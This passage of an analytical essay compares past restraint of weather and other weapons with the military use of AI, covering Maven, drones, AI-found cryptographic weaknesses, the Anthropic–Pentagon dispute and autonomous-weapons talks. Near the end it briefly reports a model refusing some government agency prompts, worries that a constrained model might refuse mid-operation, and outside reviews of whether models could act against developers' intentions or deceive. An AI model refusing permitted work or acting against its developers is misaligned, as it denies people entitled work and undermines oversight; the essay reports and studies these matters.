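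A treaty may achieve little if a government wants a weapon and expects to hide it, as happened with biological weapons. Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. AI Impacts gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what others consider unethical. The convention had no inspectors, and neither did ENMOD, so ENMOD would have been no better protection if Soviet scientists had found a way to steer hurricanes.

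Landmines and cluster munitions were useful weapons that many states banned after campaigners publicised injuries to civilians. The treaties changed what states did. Scharre and Lamberth report that governments removed or destroyed more than 53 million antipersonnel mines after signing the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and that no member of the 2008 cluster munitions convention had used the weapon by 2022. ENMOD achieved nothing comparable, because no member had a stockpile to destroy. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many members thought they were giving up weapons they were not using anyway.

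Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that calculation. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Mines harm civilians as much as they did in 1997, but these governments had come to think they might need mines to slow a Russian attack. No party to ENMOD has faced the same choice, because none has had reason to believe that a storm or an earthquake would defend its border.

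| Weapon | Military value | Exposure | Treaty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainmaking | Small and unproven | Press reports from 1971, official admission in 1974 | Adopted four years after the last flight | US flights ended in 1972, with no known return |
| Hurricane and earthquake weapons | None that anyone could deliver | No weapon to expose | Adopted in 1976 | Never built |
| Herbicides | Commanders valued defoliation | Open use, then evidence of birth defects in animals | None that the US had accepted | Large-scale US spraying ended in 1971 |
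| Blinding lasers | Some, but dazzling lasers could replace them | Concern before any use in war | Banned in 1995 | Feasible, but not fielded |
| Biological weapons | High enough for Soviet leaders | Soviet programme hidden for years | Banned in 1972 | US gave them up, Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | High for states facing invasion | Campaigns about civilian injuries | Banned in 1997 and 2008 | Many states destroyed stocks, some left from 2025 |

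Military value explains more of this pattern than exposure or law does. Treaties held most reliably where states could do without the weapon or had a legal substitute. They failed, or lost members, where a government thought the weapon might decide a war. Herbicides are the clearest reason not to treat this as an absolute rule. I did not choose the six cases at random, and six are too few to measure exactly how much each cause contributed.

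Militaries probably abandoned weather and geophysical weapons mainly because the weapons performed poorly. Poor performance is almost the whole explanation for hurricanes, earthquakes and tsunamis. It also made rainmaking easy to give up, though the administration stopped only when exposure forced it to. The treaty probably added some caution later, and much of its wording reflects what was convenient for the superpowers.

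### The risk of hindsight

Maas would object that this conclusion comes too easily. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he warns that people often misread a state's decision to give up a powerful technology by assuming that the technology "probably was never viable" and that the state would have raced to build it given any chance of success. Historians may also undercount restraint because unbuilt weapons leave few traces and arms control failures are memorable. He accepts that some governments stopped because they thought a technology would not work, but he finds others that stopped because of political infighting, public pressure or worry about the risks.

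His warning applies to rainmaking, where it would be a mistake to infer from the weak results that officials stopped because of them. The US government ended the flights for reasons other than a finding that seeding had failed, and two years later the Pentagon was still trying to keep the option.

The worry about later rationalisation applies much less to the larger weapons. American officials wrote in 1974, before they had agreed to give anything up, that nobody could control an earthquake or steer a storm. Fifty years of civilian research have since given them little reason to change their minds.

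Maas has better evidence than weather weapons that states can turn down something they are able to build. By his count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nuclear weapons work, so poor performance cannot explain those decisions, although some of these governments could rely on an ally's arsenal instead. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion.

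## Would military AI be given up for lack of usefulness?

Weather weapons did so little that armed forces lost almost nothing by giving them up. Military AI could be abandoned the same way only if commanders found it nearly as useless, but in 2026 they were buying more of it and using it in wars in Ukraine and Iran. The evidence that it is useful is strong for targeting and drones, good for cyberattacks, and thin for nuclear command and biological weapons.

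### Targeting aids and drones

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data to help US commanders find and choose targets. The journalist Jon Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion, whereas all six years of Operation Popeye cost somewhat under $200 million in today's money.

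These figures show that the armed forces want Maven but are weaker evidence of what it achieves. Stanley's job is to promote military AI, and he did not say how many of the 13,000 targets American forces would have struck without Maven. Air Force officers could likewise have boasted of how many cloud-seeding cartridges they had used over Laos. But a commander can usually find out whether a missile hit the chosen building.

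The Pentagon is also coming to depend on Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems. Giving up Maven would mean rebuilding those systems, while the aircraft that seeded clouds could go back to watching the weather. The next step is software agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool and the continuing worries about how much power agents should have.

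Drones account for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). That figure includes drones that a pilot steers by radio, so it does not measure the value of AI. AI becomes useful when jamming cuts the radio link, because software that recognises the target can guide the drone the rest of the way. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, found that AI was helping drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

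Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian drone designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. That would make them autonomous weapons. Russian drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December, though it is unclear whether they chose their own targets. Both reports can be right if such drones work against some targets but operators still do better against others.

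The US Air Force wants to have 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). No service ever planned to buy weather weapons on anything like this scale, though a plan does not prove that the aircraft will perform well.

### The cryptography announcement

Armed forces publish little about their own cyber operations, so the best public evidence of what AI can do there comes from the companies that build it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to different algorithms.

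The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

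This secrecy makes the military value hard to judge. A serious weakness might let an attacker read an opponent's messages or forge the digital signature that marks a software update as genuine, while a slight one might only shorten a calculation that would still take far too long. The companies' plans suggest they take the weaknesses seriously. They had expected to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The US government has also called for a faster switch.

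States have kept this kind of knowledge secret for decades. Britain and its allies read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine during the Second World War, and the public did not learn of it until 1974. Once governments announce a weakness, it is less useful to attackers because defenders can switch to other algorithms. But large organisations take years to switch, and an intelligence agency can store messages now and decrypt them later. There is no public evidence that the US government has used the new findings to attack anyone.

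Both companies continued the research but restricted access to the capabilities as they became more dangerous. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two earlier results. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but the December findings concerned cryptography that was in use, and the companies kept those methods secret. OpenAI took a similar approach in September with Astra, a model it judged to have reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

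Their joint statement defends this choice by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AI companies have a commercial interest in that argument. Still, two teams found such weaknesses separately within months, which is some evidence that a third could.

Intelligence agencies expect attackers to benefit from AI soon. In June 2026 a joint statement from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes it: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement is weaker evidence than the cryptographic results because it is a forecast, and the agencies making it want companies to improve their defences.

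### Nuclear command and biological weapons

AI in nuclear command could be useful for detecting an attack. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between continents, and software that sorted radar and satellite data faster would leave leaders more of that time to think. Letting AI make the launch decision would be much less useful, because a state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait and still retaliate. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

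A 1983 incident shows that a human can consider things sensors cannot measure, such as an enemy's strategy. A new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alert.

It is hard to tell how far armed forces have gone since then. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that does not mention nuclear command. But the strategy includes a project on deterrence and refers to classified annexes, so the omission means little.

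The evidence on biological weapons concerns individual users more than armies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with work relevant to such weapons, and that it had blocked possible attempts at misuse (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His remarks show that the capability is dangerous, but a terrorist may want a weapon that a general would reject, because disease takes days to work and can spread to the attacker's own troops. AI might reduce some of these drawbacks, and they did not deter the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme.

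### How soon users learn whether it worked

Operation Popeye lasted six years partly because nobody could tell whether it was working. On plausible assumptions, comparing seeded with unseeded Junes would have taken more than a century. Suppose instead that an army wants to know whether AI guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 50 to 70 per cent. With the same statistical standards, the number of launches it needs in each group is:

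n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The hit rates are only illustrative, but an army that launches thousands of drones a month could finish this test within days and keep the better version. Russia may already be collecting such evidence. It has recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine in daylight, when they are less effective, and Kryzhanivska reports that analysts warn the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, Russia is accepting worse results now in order to learn, which the US Air Force never did over Laos.

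Some cryptographic results are even easier to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and that anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtle gain in speed. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem describes the right problem.

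| Capability | What users can check fairly quickly | What they may not learn in time |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting aids and autonomous weapons | Whether the weapon hit the chosen object | Whether it was the right object, and whether hitting it helped |
| Cyberattack | Whether the attack gets into a copy of the system | Whether the real system has changed, and how far damage will spread |
| Nuclear command | How the software handles simulated attacks | Whether it would recognise a real one |
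| Biological weapons | Some properties in a laboratory | What an outbreak would do to a population |

Judgement in combat is hard to test because nobody can fight the same battle twice. If a commander accepts a target that software suggested within seconds, a hit does not show that a slower staff would have chosen worse. Rare errors are a separate difficulty. If a system errs with probability p, the number of error-free trials needed to be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than a given level is about:

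n = 3/p

Testers would need about 3,000 consecutive correct decisions, each checked against the truth, to show that a system picks the wrong target no more than once in 1,000 decisions. An error rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 13 wrong targets in a campaign of 13,000 strikes. The January strategy also calls for the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Each new model may make different mistakes, so testers could not simply carry over the results from the last one.

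Fast feedback on hits therefore encourages armies to keep using a system before they know much about its rare failures.

### Unreliability as a brake

Armed forces have restricted automated weapons after serious errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later recommended giving operators more control over the largely automatic system. But armies kept the Patriot, which is still in great demand because it can shoot down missiles that few other weapons can stop.

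Better software will not remove every reason for caution. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the unreliable answers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It also cites the crash of Lion Air flight 610, which killed almost 200 people after the pilots struggled against an automatic system responding to faulty data. A targeting system can fail in the same way if its records show a military office in a building that has since become a school. A more capable model might detect the error, but only if another source showed that the building's use had changed.

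The Pentagon has become more willing to accept errors. In its January strategy, it tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. It orders them to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for models free of suppliers' usage rules that might limit lawful military uses. A later strategy for AI on warships and with Marine units makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

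Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* objects that the Pentagon has stopped measuring success by reliability and now measures it by how fast it adopts technology. The objection is slightly unfair, since the January strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But impact is easiest to measure when a system works, and the strategy sets no comparable target for errors.

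American military AI has been through one period of disappointment. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort that included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA cut the program in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing, which is why Maas lists it among abandoned technologies in his Verfassungsblog essay. Computers later became far more powerful, researchers found better methods, and the Pentagon returned to many of the same goals. Cloud seeding, by contrast, has had longer to improve and still adds little rain.

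Today's limits may also be temporary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. It did not assess military uses, but safety that depends on limited capabilities disappears as models improve.

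In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from AI that automates research. But it said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. An army that relied on a model being too weak to do serious harm might not notice when that changed.

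### Whether AI could still be an exception

Maas names several features that seem to have helped states hold back from past technologies. Some technologies needed long development, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. In other cases a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the technology. He judged in 2022 that these features "appear absent or less strong for AI".

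Events since then support him on the first two. Companies sell each generation of models while they build the next, and the Pentagon's January strategy relies on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment. Several companies and countries are developing the technology, so no single institution can stop it. But profitable intermediate products do not guarantee a useful weapon. Cloud seeding has had paying customers since the 1940s, and armies still gave it up. AI is harder to give up because soldiers can also use many of its intermediate products.

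The best counter-argument comes from the same essay, in which Maas finds that states have held back more often than their rational interests would predict. He had earlier argued from nuclear history, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), that shared norms can slow the spread of military AI. Some of the cases in the later essay are doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol engines, although weak batteries probably mattered too. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence.

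Those programmes needed special materials and large facilities, so a government that closed one could not restart it quickly. But a government that keeps AI for logistics and intelligence would keep most of what it needs for targeting. The counter-argument is therefore more convincing for a narrow use of AI than for military AI as a whole. In the 1980s, Soviet designers considered a system that would launch a retaliatory nuclear strike automatically if the leadership had been killed. By most accounts, Soviet leaders rejected full automation but kept the part they found useful in a system called Perimeter, which left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

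## Would public exposure restrain military AI?

Exposure can restrain a military use of AI only if four things happen in turn: someone knows about the use, they tell people outside, a body with power over the armed forces takes up the matter, and the armed forces give something up. If each step had a 60 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, restraint would result only about 13 per cent of the time.

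The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. The Pentagon cleared about 1,400 people for Operation Popeye, and the secret lasted four years. If each of N people has the same small chance q of leaking in a year, the median time before the first leak is:

T = 0.69 / (N × q)

The figures from Operation Popeye imply a q of about one in 8,000. At that rate, a secret shared by 100,000 people, roughly the number who use the Maven Smart System, would last about three weeks, and one shared by 50 people would last more than a century. One case is not enough to establish q, and people probably leak more readily when something appals them. Still, armed forces can hardly hide the systems they depend on most, whereas very few people may know about a narrow use that they could easily give up.

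### Google and Project Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. The Pentagon had announced the programme, but few people knew that Google was working on it until the news site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google also pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

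Google's managers could end the company's part in Maven, but they did not control the programme, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Palantir's Maven system a "program of record", which gives it "stable funding and resourcing". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command already used it.

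Google dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025. By the end of that year, its Gemini models were running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for staff. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that two rival companies' models joined the portal in August 2026. The 2018 protest therefore deprived the Pentagon of one supplier for several years. It may also have slowed Maven, though nobody has shown by how much.

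### Reporting on Israeli targeting

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army relied on it after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

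The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The UN Secretary-General said the reports troubled him, and American officials said they were looking into them. No Israeli court, minister or parliamentary committee is known to have restricted the system as a result.

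The army had changed one practice before the investigation was published, so publication cannot have caused that change. The officers said the army had stopped mass-producing lists of junior militants to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure. The method had also become less useful, because by then most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and most people had fled them.

Later reporting on Israeli surveillance had a clearer effect. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. As with Maven, the company could withdraw only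 its own services.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public record of the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

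| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a "supply chain risk" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court rules mostly for Anthropic |
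| 25 September | A Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon's refusal to rule out these two uses does not show that it was using Claude for either. Anthropic would have struggled to find out. It had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contracts, and it could not read the military's prompts. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

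Questioning the military's use of AI also proved risky for Anthropic. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations. He later said that an Anthropic executive had raised the matter with another contractor. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

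Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling gives suppliers some protection, but it came six months after the retaliation. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A smaller supplier might keep quiet rather than risk losing business.

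Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. Lin struck it down under one, and the Washington judges upheld it under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of an operation. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. These findings are compatible, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. A commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the Pentagon tests each model before approving it, which ought to catch many such refusals.

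The appeal was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restrict what the military does with AI. Lin herself wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier, and neither court had to decide whether the military may build autonomous weapons.

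The Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier but could still get AI from other companies. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Trump's order (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Michael said that by 10 September the military had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

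Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir sells Maven, which had relied on Claude, so he had an interest in saying so. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for the switch because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's reporting. Civilian agencies were less keen to give up Anthropic. In June they were asking for its newer model, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*.

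### Letters, whistleblowers and evaluators

Employees of AI companies have kept organising. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Their employers continued to supply the Pentagon. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows widespread concern inside the industry, but it addresses the speed of research and discloses no military programme. Google's employees had more leverage in 2018 because they objected to one contract that their own managers could end.

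California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, if their work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not leaks to journalists. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would give little help to an engineer who thought a lawful military use of a model was reckless.

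Someone with a security clearance can lawfully take a classified concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, and Congress controls the funding for secret work. But the people who receive the complaint usually cannot publish it, so they have to act on it themselves. Pell could embarrass the Pentagon over rainmaking because he could publish its refusals to answer him. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many other inspectors general in January 2025, which may discourage people from taking complaints to that office.

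AI companies have also begun giving outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, the non-profit that reviewed its risk reports, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other groups, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators could discover that a model is unreliable or deceptive before anyone puts it in a weapon, and a published warning might reach military buyers.

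There is no public sign that any of the evaluators can see classified military work. At Anthropic, employee-like access would not reveal the military's prompts, because the company's own employees could not read them when the Pentagon was a customer. The EU's AI Act would not open this work to outside scrutiny either, because it excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

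### What has changed since 1972

Hersh's article made the rainmaking operation itself an embarrassment, so changing suppliers would not have helped the Nixon administration. Publicity about military AI often focuses on a company instead. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he "had many other vendors to choose from". Michael later said that depending on one company's model had been a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now deliberately uses several. The next company to refuse will have less influence than Anthropic had, unless several refuse together.

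Evidence of military AI use is also harder for outsiders to collect. Operation Popeye used aircraft and cartridges that people could count, and weather satellites could observe the clouds. A bomb crater looks the same whether an analyst or a model chose the target. Software can keep much better records than aircrews did, including every prompt and how many seconds a reviewer spent on it. Those records would be excellent evidence, but the armed forces decide whether to keep them and who may read them.

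Officials also now announce much of what a reporter might once have exposed. Defense Secretary Laird's false denial made the rainmaking story worse, but Hegseth's department published its demand for "any lawful use" in January, and the Pentagon's AI chief has boasted about how many targets Maven helped to strike. Familiarity with AI may also have weakened the reaction to its military use. In 2018 people resigned over a contract for labelling drone video, but Maven's promotion to a permanent targeting system caused no comparable revolt. However, people who use chatbots every day know that AI makes mistakes, so a fatal error by a military system might anger the public more than the system's existence does.

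The largest difference is how much the military would lose by stopping. Commanders lost little when the rainmaking ended, but they now depend on Maven. It would take a larger scandal, or an order from Congress, to end its use.

### Stopping one use

Exposure has worked better against particular uses of a technology. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The programme was classified and ran on computers, which made it more like military AI than rainmaking was. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended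 it the next month.

The NSA kept using computers to search communications. It also kept a programme that collects foreigners' messages from American internet companies, which officials considered far more valuable than the phone records. Exposure ended the collection of phone records because the agency could do without them, the people affected were voters, and Congress could describe exactly what had to stop.

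Exposure is more likely to stop mass surveillance of Americans with AI than autonomous weapons, the other use Anthropic forbids, because the surveillance would meet the last two conditions. Its victims could sue and vote, which victims of an autonomous weapon abroad usually can't do, and commanders would value the surveillance less than the weapon.

Publicity could also stop a plan to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Senior officers already say that AI must never make that decision, so a leak would expose them as hypocrites. They could drop the plan and still keep AI that helps detect missiles. But very few people would know about the plan, which makes a leak less likely.

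Exposing a cyberweapon can make it useless, even if no one is ashamed of it, because the software's maker can repair the flaw it exploits. But publishing the flaw also helps attackers break into computers that haven't been repaired. When the NSA learned that someone had stolen one of its tools for breaking into Windows computers, it warned Microsoft, which released a repair in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry software, which disrupted British hospitals whose computers lacked the repair.

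Strikes that no person reviews are harder to stop than they seem, because an army can respond to a scandal by adding a human reviewer. This changes little if the reviewer has 20 seconds and approves nearly everything. To find out whether the review is more than a formality, a journalist or legislator would have to ask for the review times, the share of suggested targets that reviewers reject, and the errors found afterwards.

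## Could a treaty like the 1977 convention restrain military AI?

In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 128-member treaty that bans blinding lasers. Early on 21 November, more than ten hours past their deadline, delegates told a group of government experts to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". States will decide only after that whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, Jurist reports.

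The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers such as the European Union, and delegates had to talk informally to get around the obstruction. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier, asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in the draft through to the wording that states adopted. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed.

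| Time | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely restating existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference's result was a small step, although the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". In 2023, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), states had asked the same experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Three years later the experts may write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided.

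Most governments wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from midway through the conference, though Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign also claims 130 supporters worldwide. That is more than the CCW's membership, so it must include countries with no say in the decision.

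Binding rules on autonomous weapons now have about as much support as ENMOD had in 1976, when the UN General Assembly adopted it with 96 votes. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote ENMOD, and smaller states complained that it was too weak. In 2026 the smaller states proposed the text on autonomous weapons, which the two large military powers then weakened.

### The case for new rules and the case against

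Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. Those laws require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm, but they set no standard for how reliably a machine must do so or who is responsible for its mistakes. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. After the conference, ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. Many campaigners also want to act before such weapons become too common to regulate easily. Senator Pell made a similar argument for banning weather weapons early, but it is weaker for autonomous weapons because armies already value the technology and, by some reports, have started to use it.

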